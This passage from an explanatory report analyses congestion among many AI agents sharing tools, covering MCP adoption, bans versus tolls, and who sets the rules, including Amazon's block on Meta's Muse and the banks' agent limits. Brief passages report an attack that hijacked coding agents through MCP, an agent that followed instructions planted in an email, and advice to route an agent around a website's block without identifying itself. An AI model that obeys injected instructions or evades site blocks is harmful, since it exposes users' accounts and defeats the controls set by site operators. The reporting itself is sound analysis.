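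None of this affects the restaurants' ordinary web pages. An agent that can operate a browser can fill in the booking form as a person would, or it can use another platform. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorted 177,000 MCP tools by the actions they allow, with a separate category for general-purpose tools. An agent with one such tool can get around many narrow prohibitions. In the invoice example, an agent that can run its own code could write a program to translate between the two formats without the connector.

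A limit is harder to avoid when it is enforced at the resource that agents crowd. If the restaurants' shared reservation database accepted only one hold per person per evening, the limit would apply to both the tool and the web page. For the invoices, the checking service could refuse any job that the shared extraction service had already processed, regardless of how the agent had translated it. But a limit at the resource also restricts people who use the web page themselves, and it requires a reliable way to recognize the same person or job under another name.

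### What the agent protocols restrict

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and it has since become the usual way to connect agents to business tools, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic handed governance of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next release for 30 March 2027, and the July 2026 version is current until then.

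Some parts of the protocol can limit what agents do, and others only describe tools or give messages a common form.

| Part of MCP | What it does | Whether it limits actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Names the tools on offer | Yes, within that server |
| Authorization | Ties requests to the user's permissions | Yes, but it is optional |
| Input schema | States which values a tool accepts | Yes, because servers must check inputs |
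| Rate limit | Restricts how often agents call tools | Yes, but the protocol sets no number |
| User confirmation | Lets a person refuse a call | Only where the application offers it |
| Tool annotations | Describe how a tool behaves | No |
| Message format | Makes requests and replies readable to both sides | No |

Even the compulsory parts are written rules that developers can ignore. The specification requires servers to control access. But Forkast reports that the security company Trend Micro found 492 MCP servers on the open network without authentication or encryption, so anybody could use their 1,402 tools.

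Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google, lets an agent publish a description of itself so that other agents can find it and send it tasks. Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, name three protocols for purchases: x402, the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol. These mainly standardize how agents and sellers exchange offers, orders and payments. A seller that uses x402 can also limit what an agent does by refusing access until it pays, but the seller sets the price and may consider only its own revenue.

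None of MCP's rules for tools is aimed at collective effects. The closest is a security requirement that servers limit the rate of tool calls. Servers can meet it with a separate limit for each agent, which would not keep agents off the connector. Agent2Agent and the payment protocols deal with one task or one purchase at a time, and do not appear to contain a rule aimed at collective effects either.

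MCP makes it easier to add a quota. Since July 2026, each tool call has had to name the tool in a header, a label outside the main message. A gateway between agents and their tools can therefore limit calls without reading their contents, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. The gateway could enforce a quota on the connector, provided that all the agents went through it.

A common protocol can also create a Braess-like loss. The 4,000 agents were better off when the two services could not read each other's formats, because the incompatibility kept each agent from using both. MCP is meant to remove this kind of incompatibility. Jesus and Morrison present it as a way to build one server for every compatible agent instead of a separate connection for each. Adopting the protocol is usually an improvement, but an operator that does so should run the with-and-without test.

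### How many websites use these standards

Jesus and Morrison work for Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that sells services to website owners. In April 2026, Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, leaving out categories such as advertising servers. It found robots.txt files on 78 per cent of sites, mostly written for search engines, and Content Signals on 4 per cent. Two newer standards, MCP server cards and API catalogs, together appeared on fewer than 15 sites. The cards describe a site's tools before an agent connects, and the catalogs list a site's interfaces for other programs.

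LLMBase's *Agent Standards* (2026) republishes later counts from Cloudflare's continuing scans. The table sets them beside the April figures.

| Standard | April 2026 | 12 October 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 78% | 90,723 sites | 99,053 sites |
| Content Signals | 4% | 2,679 sites | 10,366 sites |
| MCP server cards | Fewer than 15 sites, together with API catalogs | 554 sites | 878 sites |
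| API catalogs | Fewer than 15 sites, together with server cards | 672 sites | 1,077 sites |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Not reported | 3,681 sites | 5,709 sites |

Server cards and API catalogs have clearly spread but remain rare. LLMBase doesn't give the number of sites scanned. If robots.txt was still on 78 per cent of them in November, the scan covered about 127,000 sites, of which 0.7 per cent had a server card and 0.8 per cent had an API catalog (author's arithmetic).

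The figures for Content Signals are less reliable. According to freeCodeCamp, a scan in May covered 111,076 domains. If the April scan was about as large, 4 per cent was roughly 4,400 sites (author's arithmetic), which would mean the count fell by October and then nearly quadrupled in six weeks. The October and November readings also cover periods of different lengths, and the scanner may have changed what it counts. Server cards may be undercounted, because scanners look in a location that the format permits but does not recommend, as Lumar's *MCP server card* points out.

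Scans of public websites also miss most uses of MCP, since many servers run on users' own machines or inside companies. *MCP-Eco* (2026) found 78,302 software projects that appear to be MCP servers. According to IntuitionLabs, the main MCP software kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month in July 2026, although automated systems can download the same kit many times.

There is less evidence about Agent2Agent. Symbiont, a company that promotes such standards, looked for an Agent2Agent description file on 150 domains related to AI and found none besides its own. It checked for only one file name, and 150 domains is a small sample.

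Information that would help agents voluntarily limit their requests is also scarce. In veda.ng's census, only 0.72 per cent of domains sent headers stating their rate limits.

### When everyone depends on the same interface

A shared interface can fail for all its users at once, and it can push them towards the same choices. Such interfaces are already concentrated. The veda.ng census found live MCP servers on 910 of the 50,000 domains, including clothing stores, golf shops and booksellers, and all 910 offered the same catalogue search tool from one commerce platform. The platform is probably Shopify, since ora's *The state of agent readiness* (2026) reports that every Shopify shop became reachable through MCP by default that spring. A fault in that tool could cut agents off from all 910 shops.

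Suppose each shop instead had its own interface, which failed one day in 100, while the shared one fails one day in 1,000. With separate interfaces, about nine of the 910 shops would be unreachable on an average day. The shared interface would cause a tenth as many shop outages in total, but all 910 shops would be unreachable together about once every three years (author's arithmetic). Agents can easily buy elsewhere when only nine shops are unreachable, so the shared interface may be worse for their users even though it is more reliable.

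Attacks can also spread through shared connections. Forkast describes an attack, which the company Tenet Security disclosed in June 2026, that hijacked coding agents through services connected by MCP. It succeeded 85 per cent of the time across several products from different companies, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Weaknesses in individual servers also seem common. An automated check in *My Credentials, Please* (2026) flagged 2,818 of 4,292 servers, about two-thirds (author's arithmetic), for potential vulnerabilities. Some flagged servers may not be vulnerable, and neither source compares MCP with custom-built connections, which might be no safer.

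Defenders of shared interfaces can reply that one repair fixes the problem for everybody. The platform that switched on MCP for its shops can correct a fault or add a restriction in all of them at once, whereas separate interfaces would need hundreds of repairs. Thousands of independently written servers can also share a protocol without sharing code, so a programming error in one need not affect the others. But the attack on coding agents suggests that this independence has limits, because different products may trust the same kind of message.

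Common behaviour is harder to measure, and the evidence for it is indirect. Models choose tools by reading their descriptions, so the quality of a description can change what agents do, as *MCP-Eco* notes. A platform could therefore shift the choices of agents at hundreds of shops by rewriting one sentence of a description. MCP also recommends that servers always list tools in the same order, which reduces computing costs. If agents tend to pick the first suitable tool, a ban on the connector could send all 4,000 to whichever shared service is listed first.

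A shared interface can also prevent this herding. MCP allows the tool list to depend on a user's credentials, so the operator could offer the shared extraction service to half the accounts and the shared checking service to the other half, and leave the connector off both lists. The agents would then split evenly without coordinating.

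## What a restriction costs individual users, and when a price does better

When 4,000 identical agents are working, a ban on the connector cuts every job from 80 seconds to 65. Real users differ, and a ban that helps most of them can badly hurt a few. A rule-setter who knows about this harm can look for a rule that forbids less, or charge for the connector instead of banning it.

### Four kinds of cost

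A restriction may leave some users unable to do a task at all. An agent whose user has no local tools needs both shared services, so it cannot process an invoice without the connector. The rule-setter can measure this by the share of jobs that agents have no permitted way to finish.

A ban can also leave urgent work slower than it needs to be. At full load, the ban does speed up urgent jobs, which would otherwise take 80 seconds like the rest. But urgent users would be best served by a quota that let only 500 agents use the connector, because those agents would finish in 45 seconds, 20 seconds sooner than under the ban.

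When few agents are working, a ban takes away a useful option. With 2,000 agents, that option makes each job 15 seconds slower, so whoever sets the rule has to add up the ban's gains and losses over a whole day or week.

The least visible drawback is that agents have less room to adapt. Suppose a faulty update disables the local checking tool on every machine. Under the ban, all 4,000 agents have to extract the figures locally and check them on the shared service, which takes 45 + 40 = 85 seconds. With the connector, they would need 80. If the update disabled both local tools, nobody could finish a job under the ban (author's arithmetic). The rule-setter can estimate this effect by simulating the loss of each remaining option in turn and counting the jobs that fail or slow down.

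### Measuring the loss

The simplest overall measure of a restriction is the share of the action space it removes. An agent can do each of the two steps on a shared service or locally, so the ban removes one of four ways of working. But this measure counts useless and vital actions equally. In the earlier game with two producers, the cap removes about three times as many possible outputs as the ban on a middle range (author's arithmetic), yet both firms produce 27 units under either rule.

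A second measure is the loss to the worst-affected user, or

max (payoff without the rule − payoff with the rule), over all users

Suppose one of the 4,000 agents has local tools that take ten minutes per step. The ban raises its time by 540 seconds, from 80 to 620, but saves the other agents about 60,000 seconds in total. The ban therefore saves time overall, but exempting this one agent would save more. Compared with a full ban, the exemption would save that agent 580 seconds and add about 20 seconds to the others' combined time (author's arithmetic).

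Oesterle and colleagues give a similar example with cars at a junction. If a hundred cars each wait five seconds, the total wait is the same as if one car waits 500 seconds and the rest drive straight through. They suggest that a rule-setter could also count inequality, for instance by measuring the variance of the waiting times. Inequality alone is a poor guide, though, because when all 4,000 agents use the connector, they are all equally slow.

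### Choosing the rule that forbids least

When several rules would work, *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing one that forbids as little as possible. The paper starts from useful laws, which let agents reach their goals, and also requires that the laws prevent unsafe outcomes such as collisions. A useful law is minimal if removing any of its prohibitions would mean it was no longer useful.

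*Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (2000) gives an example in which several robots move around a ring of stations. At each step, a robot can move one station clockwise or counterclockwise, or stay where it is. Two robots collide if they are at the same station. Each robot can see whether the two stations on either side of it are occupied.

One useful law requires every robot to keep moving clockwise. The robots never collide, and each can reach any station within one lap. But the law leaves them no choices, and a robot on a ring of 100 stations needs 99 steps to reach the station just behind it (author's arithmetic).

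A looser law also works. A robot may always move clockwise, may stay put if the station behind it is empty, and may move back if the two stations behind it are empty. Staying put is safe because no robot is close enough behind to run into it, and moving back is safe because no other robot can reach the same station. Any robot can still complete a lap, and if the two stations behind it are empty, it can reach the nearer one in a single step (author's check).

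Fitoussi and Tennenholtz value this freedom because agents' goals and abilities change. A robot with a new errand can choose a new route without waiting for the designer to rewrite the law. They also expect less restrictive laws to be easier to enforce.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz acknowledge that minimality does not always settle the choice. A system can have several minimal laws that forbid different things, and the designer then needs another criterion. They also consider simplicity, meaning how little an agent must be able to do to follow the law. A robot without sensors could obey either law by always moving clockwise, but it could not use the looser law's extra freedom because it could not tell whether the stations behind it were empty. Finding out how far a designer can relax an existing law is also at least as computationally hard as finding a useful law in the first place.

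Minimality has two further problems when the loss is Braess-like. It doesn't account for how much each forbidden action matters to users, so it gives no basis for choosing between a rule that burdens many people slightly and one that burdens a few severely. It can also leave too little margin for growth in the number of agents. With 3,000 agents, the connector does no harm, so the minimal rule forbids nothing. If another 1,000 agents arrive, everyone's job will take 80 seconds, although banning the connector would have kept it to 65.

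### When some jobs are urgent

Suppose that a second matters four times as much to 500 of the 4,000 agents as it does to the rest. To count this, the rule-setter can multiply an urgent agent's time by four before adding up the total. Under the ban, the weighted total is 65 × (3,500 + 4 × 500) = 357,500. If only the 500 urgent agents may use the connector, they take 45 seconds and the others take 67.5, so the total is

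3,500 × 67.5 + 500 × 4 × 45 = 326,250

which is about 9 per cent lower (author's arithmetic). The ordinary agents lose 2.5 seconds each and the urgent ones gain 20.

But the rule-setter has to know which agents are urgent. If it asks them, every agent has a reason to claim urgency, because an ordinary agent that does so cuts its time from 67.5 seconds to about 45. If the rule-setter believes them all, all 4,000 use the connector and take 80 seconds. If it keeps the limit of 500 and picks among the claimants by lottery, the weighted total averages about 355,800 (author's arithmetic), hardly better than a ban. Almost all the benefit of the exemption therefore depends on giving it to the right agents.

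### A toll on the connector

A price makes it expensive to falsely claim urgency. Suppose a second is worth one cent to an ordinary agent and four cents to an urgent one, and each use of the connector carries a toll of 22.5 cents. When the 500 urgent agents are using it, an ordinary agent could save slightly less than 22.5 seconds by joining them, which is worth less to it than the toll. An urgent agent saves the same time but values it at about 90 cents. So the urgent agents pay and the ordinary ones stay away, without anyone having to ask which agents are urgent.

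The toll raises $112.50. If the operator divides this equally among all 4,000 agents, each gets about 2.8 cents. An ordinary agent then loses the equivalent of 64.7 seconds, slightly less than under the ban. The table compares the rules (author's arithmetic). It converts payments into seconds at each agent's own rate, so 22.5 cents counts as 22.5 seconds for an ordinary agent and about 5.6 for an urgent one.

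| Rule | Cost to an ordinary agent | Cost to an urgent agent | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80 | 80 | 440,000 |
| Ban | 65 | 65 | 357,500 |
| Connector for urgent agents only | 67.5 | 45 | 326,250 |
| Toll, operator keeps the money | 67.5 | 50.6 | 337,500 |
| Toll, operator returns the money | 64.7 | 49.9 | 326,250 |

The toll with a refund is the only rule in the table that makes both groups better off than the ban does. The operator doesn't need to know exactly how much urgent agents value their time, because any toll between 22.5 and 90 cents separates the two groups.

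The same toll works at other loads. An ordinary agent pays it only while the shared service that replaces its local tool takes less than 22.5 seconds. A self-adjusting quota should also aim for that time. With 3,000 ordinary agents, 1,500 pay the toll, which matches the best quota at that load. With 2,000, all of them pay, are refunded, and finish in 40 seconds, as they would without a rule (author's arithmetic).

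With a refund, a deployer could register idle agents just to collect 2.8 cents for each. The operator could instead pay the refund for each finished job, but it would then have to watch for fake jobs.

### When nobody returns the money

Under marginal cost pricing, each user pays for the delay it causes others. The usual argument for it ignores the burden of the payments, since users could get the money back. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) studies the case where the money is not returned. It counts each user's cost as travel time plus tolls, and compares tolls with removing links from the network.

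For networks where delays rise linearly with traffic, they find that marginal cost pricing does not lower this combined cost, and that no tolls can lower it more than removing links can. When delays rise more steeply, tolls can do better than removal. This makes sense because turning away a few users can then save the others a lot of time, and a toll can do that without emptying the link.

The invoice example has straight-line delays and follows the pattern. If all 4,000 agents are ordinary, marginal cost pricing would charge 22.5 cents for each shared service. Each agent's delay and tolls together would be equivalent to 90 seconds of delay, which is worse than the 80 seconds with no rule. A toll of 22.5 cents on the connector alone would reduce the total to 67.5 seconds, still worse than the ban's 65. For the agents, a toll they never get back is just like a delay, and raising it helps only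 until nobody uses the connector (author's arithmetic).

When some users are urgent, however, even a toll that the operator keeps gives a lower weighted total than a ban, as the table shows, because it reserves the connector for the agents that value it most. Ordinary agents each lose 2.5 seconds as a result. *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, by Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, considers drivers who trade time for money at different rates and shows that tolls can still produce the split of traffic with the lowest total travel time.

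An operator also has to find the right toll. In a system more complicated than the example, it could search for one in simulation. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to do this. Simulated agents learn to pursue their own interests under a given set of charges or rewards, then a search program adjusts the charges based on the outcome and runs the simulation again. The paper reports tests on a logistics problem with 2,000 agents and on traffic in part of London, where tolls spread the cars more evenly. The method requires a good estimate of what agents want. If the simulation undervalued the ordinary agents' time, the resulting toll could be too low to keep them off the connector.

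### The case for restrictions

Unlike a ban, a toll requires a way to make and collect payments. Many agents have no authority to spend money, a free service may have no billing system, and collecting a fraction of a cent can cost more than the payment.

Supporters also argue that restrictions are fairer. In simulations by Oesterle and colleagues, road closures treated drivers more equally than tolls did. The researchers consider such equality potentially "crucial for the quality and acceptance of a governance scheme", especially when the rules affect people. They add that a restriction works on agents that simply pursue their usual goals, whereas some other approaches need agents built to understand social norms.

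Unequal wealth makes the objection to tolls stronger. Suppose that nobody is in a hurry, but 500 users are rich enough that a cent matters to them only a quarter as much as it does to the others. They will pay the toll just as the urgent users did, and the operator cannot tell the two groups apart. If the operator keeps the money, everyone else is 2.5 seconds worse off than under a ban so that the rich can finish sooner. If the operator refunds it, the others are still slightly better off (author's arithmetic), so fairness depends heavily on who gets the money.

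*Time-Equitable Dynamic Tolling Scheme For Single Bottlenecks* (2020) compared toll schemes at a traffic bottleneck. The scheme with the largest total benefit also had the largest gap between groups in what they gained relative to what they paid. Another scheme eliminated the gap but had the smallest total benefit.

*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* reports that reviews of road pricing generally find benefits greater than costs, but that most of the improvement comes from people driving less, not from drivers taking better routes. If a toll on the connector worked the same way, some of the apparent gain would come from users who gave up on running their jobs.

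A uniform ban is fair in the sense that it gives everyone the same options, but it affects some more than others. The agent with the ten-minute local tools loses nine minutes under a ban, while a toll would let it avoid that delay by paying 22.5 cents.

### Credits, turns and places in the queue

An operator can ration access by urgency without money. *CARMA* (2022) describes a scheme that manages congestion at a bottleneck with credits commuters cannot trade. The paper proves that the scheme treats people with different incomes equally and leaves every commuter better off than having no policy. In its simulations, the credits reduced congestion almost as much as the best tolls.

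Each agent could receive one credit to use the connector for every eight jobs. If one in eight of each agent's jobs is urgent, at random times, each agent does best to save its credits for urgent jobs. About 500 agents then use the connector at any time, and the weighted total falls by the same 9 per cent as when the rule-setter could identify urgent jobs itself (author's arithmetic). The scheme works less well if the same 500 users are always in a hurry, because each can use the connector only for every eighth job. It fails if everyone saves their credits for the last day of the month and uses them together.

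Drivers can also take turns on the slower routes, but it may take a long time to give everyone a fair share. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) calculates exact rotations for 2,078 combinations of start and destination in Barcelona. On average, a rotation took more than 31 days to even out the drivers' travel times. A method for shortening the rotations reduced the median from 16 days to 11, but the longest still took 777 days. A quicker rule of thumb greatly reduced the inequality but didn't always eliminate it. Agents that each do thousands of jobs a day would complete a rotation of a few hundred jobs in less than a day.

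Waiting time can also serve as an incentive. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) uses waiting times at automated intersections to influence which routes drivers choose. On a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, incentives of up to two minutes closed 71.1 per cent of the gap between selfish routing and the best possible routing, and incentives of up to half a minute closed 51.3 per cent. The gap was small, so the larger incentives cut total travel time by only about 2.5 per cent (author's arithmetic). Even so, a service that already keeps a queue could try something similar by serving agents earlier if they did not use the connector.

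### Agents that share losses or take advice

Reward-sharing changes agents' objectives, so that they need neither a toll nor a ban. In D3C, a method by Gemp and colleagues, agents learn to give weight to one another's losses. An agent might try to minimize 0.9 times its own loss plus 0.3 times a second agent's and 0.5 times a third's. The weights only redistribute losses, so the total stays the same. Each agent starts out selfish, keeps its weights while its loss is falling, and changes them otherwise.

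In the invoice example, agents would have to care a good deal about one another. If each counted others' time half as much as its own, 2,000 would still use the connector and the average job would take 67.5 seconds, longer than under a ban. They would reach the best split, with 500 on the connector, only if they counted everyone's time equally. If they counted others' time less than an eighth as much as their own, all 4,000 would keep using it (author's arithmetic).

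D3C guarantees only a balanced budget, meaning that the total loss stays the same when agents share it. Gemp and colleagues cite an economic theorem that no mechanism can always be efficient, balance its budget, attract willing participants and give them no reason to deviate. They aim to satisfy the other three conditions approximately, and report experiments in which agents did better by taking part.

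Recommendations are gentler still, since agents can ignore them. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, simple learning agents repeatedly choose routes in Braess's network while a recommender sends each agent signals. The agents learn separately what each signal seems to be worth. Even with many agents, the recommender can steer the group to the best overall outcome by choosing which agent sees which signal.

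The method works because the agents learn imperfectly. The paper notes that in large routing games of this kind, fully rational players end up in the ordinary equilibrium whatever advice they receive. It also conjectures that rewards could steer learners that eventually find the best action for themselves, but recommendations could not. A capable agent would notice that it finishes sooner by ignoring advice about the connector. Recommendations are therefore likely to work least well on the agents among which Braess-like losses occur most reliably.

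### Users whose agents learn slowly

Some users lose because their agents are slow to adjust when the options change. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* simulates 200 learning agents, 100 from each of two starting points, on a version of Braess's network and on a simplified Amsterdam metro. In some runs, the agents from one starting point learned up to five times as fast as the others.

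On the Braess network, adding the link raises total travel time at equilibrium from 300 to 400. When both groups learned at the same rate, they did about equally well. When one learned faster, the slower group had longer trips from the time the link opened until the end of the simulation. Total efficiency was about the same in both cases, so a rule-setter looking only at the total would have missed this gap. Removing the link would help the slow learners as well as the group as a whole.

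The metro is a harder case because its new lines are useful. In equilibrium, the North–South line lowers total cost by about 24 per cent (author's arithmetic) and halves the gap between commuters from the west and the east. But when the eastern group learned faster, western commuters ended up with longer trips than in equilibrium. Closing the line to protect them would give up a large gain. The paper instead suggests giving slow learners better information or introducing changes in phases. Its agents learn by simple trial and error, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to language models.

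Lifting a ban can also temporarily hurt agents that are slow to notice the change. Suppose the rule-setter reopens the connector at night, when 2,000 agents are working, and half of them notice. Those agents now take 30 seconds per job, but the others take 60, five seconds longer than under the ban. Once everyone has switched, each job takes 40 seconds (author's arithmetic). Telling the slower agents first would avoid much of this loss.

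### Lifting a restriction

An agent may also keep avoiding an option long after it becomes available again. In the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, one of two servers had recovered from a failure, but a delayed status report still listed it as down. In one test, agents running on GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 had no record of a success on that server when they decided whether to try it. With the basic instructions, or with an added reminder of the rules, they never tried it in 1,152 decisions.

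A 69-word explanation that the server could recover and would then stay available did help, but it had almost no effect when the status report was brief. When the report gave more detail, including a separate observation time for each server, Luna chose the recovered server 58 per cent of the time and Haiku 99 per cent. In a longer version of the task, with the brief report and a count of recent requests, the explanation cut Luna's missed deadlines from 61 per cent to 7 per cent.

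The experiment involved a repaired server rather than a lifted rule, but an agent that believes the connector is still off limits has the same reason not to try it. The rule-setter should therefore explain from the start that the ban can end, and put a time on every notice about its status. Otherwise, users may continue to go without the connector after the ban has ended.

Agents may also all return at once. In the same test, almost all the Haiku agents rushed to the recovered server, and they completed an average of 6.1 of the eight jobs the two servers could have handled. Luna's agents were more hesitant. They split between the servers and completed 7.5. A rush would do no harm if the rule-setter reopened the connector to 2,000 agents at night, because all of them would be better off using it. But if the rule-setter reopened only 500 places by day, most of the 4,000 agents might ask for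 one and be refused, so it would do better to invite agents in small groups.

Somebody also has to be the first to try a server after it recovers. When Haiku agents could see how many requests had succeeded at each server in the previous round, they missed 20 per cent of their deadlines, compared with 74 per cent when they could not. In nine of the 12 groups that saw these counts, a request succeeded at the recovered server early enough to inform the last decision. A rule-setter could produce such a success itself by running a test job through the reopened connector and publishing the result.

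## Who can set the restrictions

To ban the connector only when a ban helps, a rule-setter would have to know how many agents are working, be able to block every route to the connector, and care how long the agents' users wait. Nobody is well placed to do all three. The table compares seven possible rule-setters, based on the author's assessment.

| Rule-setter | What it can see | What it can enforce | Whose interests it mainly serves | How fast it can change a rule |
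|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own agents, on many services | Limits built into its agents | Its customers and owners | Days or weeks |
| Deployer | Its own agents and how urgent their jobs are | Budgets and permissions for those agents | Its own | Minutes |
| Platform | Every request to its own service | Refusal of requests | Its owners, then its users | Minutes |
| Network intermediary | Traffic to many websites | Blocks and rate limits that its clients choose | The websites that pay it | Minutes |
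| Standards body | Little or no live traffic | Nothing directly | The members that write the standard | Months or years |
| Government | Whatever companies disclose | Fines and court orders | The public, in principle | Months or years |
| The agents | Their shared surroundings | Only what the platform carries out | Their users | One round of voting |

### What each rule-setter can do about the connector

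A developer can build a limit into every copy of its agent. Meta, for instance, has a monitoring agent called Sentinel approve anything that its personal agent, Muse, sends online, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. But a limit that one developer adopts alone mostly helps other developers' customers. Suppose a developer supplies 1,000 of the 4,000 invoice agents and stops them from using the connector. Its customers still wait 80 seconds, while everyone else's wait falls to 70. If it supplied 2,000 agents, its customers would wait 75 seconds and everyone else 60. If it supplied fewer than 1,000, its customers would wait longer than before (author's arithmetic). So a small developer has no reason to go first, even if it understands the problem.

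Developers also want their agents to finish the job. OpenAI's agent, Dots, signs its requests when it works from OpenAI's cloud, so websites can recognize it. Maynard, a security director at the network company Akamai, quotes OpenAI advising customers to have the agent try through their own computer if a website blocks the cloud browser. The agent does not identify itself when it works that way, so anyone who restricts agents at the website level has to account for such advice.

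A deployer knows which of its jobs are urgent and can change its agents' limits in minutes. The deployer whose 11 coding agents overloaded a service in April 2026 could have started them a few seconds apart without asking anyone. But when a loss is spread over many deployers, each has as little reason to limit its agents as a small developer does.

A platform sees every request that reaches its service, whoever developed the agent, and can refuse any of them. But it may also profit from the collective loss. Suppose the two shared invoice services charge one cent per use. With the connector, all 4,000 agents use both services and pay $80. Under a ban, each agent uses only one, and the services earn $40. The ban would save users 60,000 seconds, worth $600 at a cent a second, but the services' owners would lose $40 by imposing it (author's arithmetic). A company that sells local tools would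 have the opposite incentive and would favour a ban even at night.

Network intermediaries such as Akamai carry or filter traffic for many websites, so they could apply one limit on many sites at once, but their clients decide whether to use it. Akamai's July 2026 report found that commerce companies put more than 90 per cent of AI bot activity in a monitor-only category. Maynard recommends different rules for different actions, such as letting agents browse a catalogue freely but checking every purchase. The advice is sensible, although Akamai sells the tools for it. Such rules do not solve the problem of counting agents, because an agent that uses an ordinary browser with its user's login looks much like the user.

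Standards bodies can help websites count requests from each company's agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued the specification for robots.txt, but visitors follow such files voluntarily. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes a newer protocol, Web Bot Auth, in which an agent's operator signs each request with a private key. The website checks the signature against a public key and learns which company operates the agent. These signatures would make a quota for each company much easier to enforce.

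A standards body is too slow to set the quota. For example, the Model Context Protocol's next release comes eight months after its current one. The Agentic AI Foundation, which governs the protocol, could define how a service announces a limit and let the operator decide what the limit is on a given night.

Governments can impose limits on companies that would never agree to them, but existing laws mostly deal with what a single system does. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by the risk of their intended use, which does not depend on how many copies are running. By this measure, an agent that processes invoices is equally risky whether it runs alone or alongside 3,999 others. In the United States, the most important decisions of 2026 on agents' access to websites came from courts, in a case between two companies.

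### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. The agent can browse websites, fill in forms and buy things for its user. On 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse from its store. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse entirely. People who tried to shop there with Muse saw a message saying that access by an unauthorized agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to.

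In a spokesperson's statement reported in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, Amazon argues that an agent that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decision about whether to take part. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and can open their account pages and order histories. It says its own agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

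Meta replies that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. The agent runs in an isolated virtual machine and asks its user to confirm sensitive actions. If these safeguards work, they address much of the complaint about passwords, but they do not reveal to Amazon that an agent is in its store. However, secrecy is a reason to exclude only agents that hide, and TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that Amazon bars all outside agents from shopping there.

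Amazon also has money at stake. By late November the two companies were negotiating, and Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reports that search results and advertising were two of the main issues. Amazon's advertising business is worth $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its yearly revenue, and Muse could bypass the advertisements. Amazon's executives worry that agents will weaken the store's relationship with its customers. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value", which sounds like a toll that the platform would keep.

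Meta's motives are commercial too. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by October, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called shopping Muse's top use.

Amazon had already tried to enforce a similar limit in court. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, under a federal law against unauthorized access to computers. A judge ordered the agent off Amazon's store in March 2026, but the order never took effect because Perplexity appealed. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the order.

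The ruling depended on how Comet works. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the browser runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded, on the evidence it had, that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the store. It also said a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The same reasoning may not protect Meta, because Muse's browser runs on Meta's servers.

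Amazon still has other ways to enforce its rule. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) notes that retailers can sue over breaches of their terms of service and block agents technically. The case against Perplexity also continues. In September, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had told the appeals court something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

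### The banks' limits on outside agents

On 13 October 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told analysts that the bank would not let in just any outside agent. "You don't want rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them," he said, as quoted in Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The bank confirmed that it already stopped agents from logging in with customers' passwords. Agents can still read some account data through approved services such as Plaid, which connect bank accounts to other software, but they cannot send money or pay bills. According to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026), the bank wants to offer secure connections for agents but has set no date.

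Other banks have set slightly different limits. Citi allows read-only access through approved providers, and Bank of America's chief executive wants a person involved whenever money leaves an account. The brokerage Charles Schwab is building a connection through the Model Context Protocol that would let agents see balances and do research but not move money, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

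There is a good security argument for these limits. Customers had given agents their passwords, and some agents appeared to do things nobody had asked for. Early testers of Instinct, another personal agent, also got worrying results. According to Maynard, one of them put instructions in an email and the agent followed them. An agent that obeys strangers' emails and has access to a bank account could send those strangers money.

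It is also unclear who would pay for a mistake. If a customer hands over a password, the bank may struggle to call the resulting transfer unauthorized. But there is little evidence of harm. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed case of a customer losing money, and Morgan Stanley, which also blocks agents, said it had seen no rogue ones on its systems.

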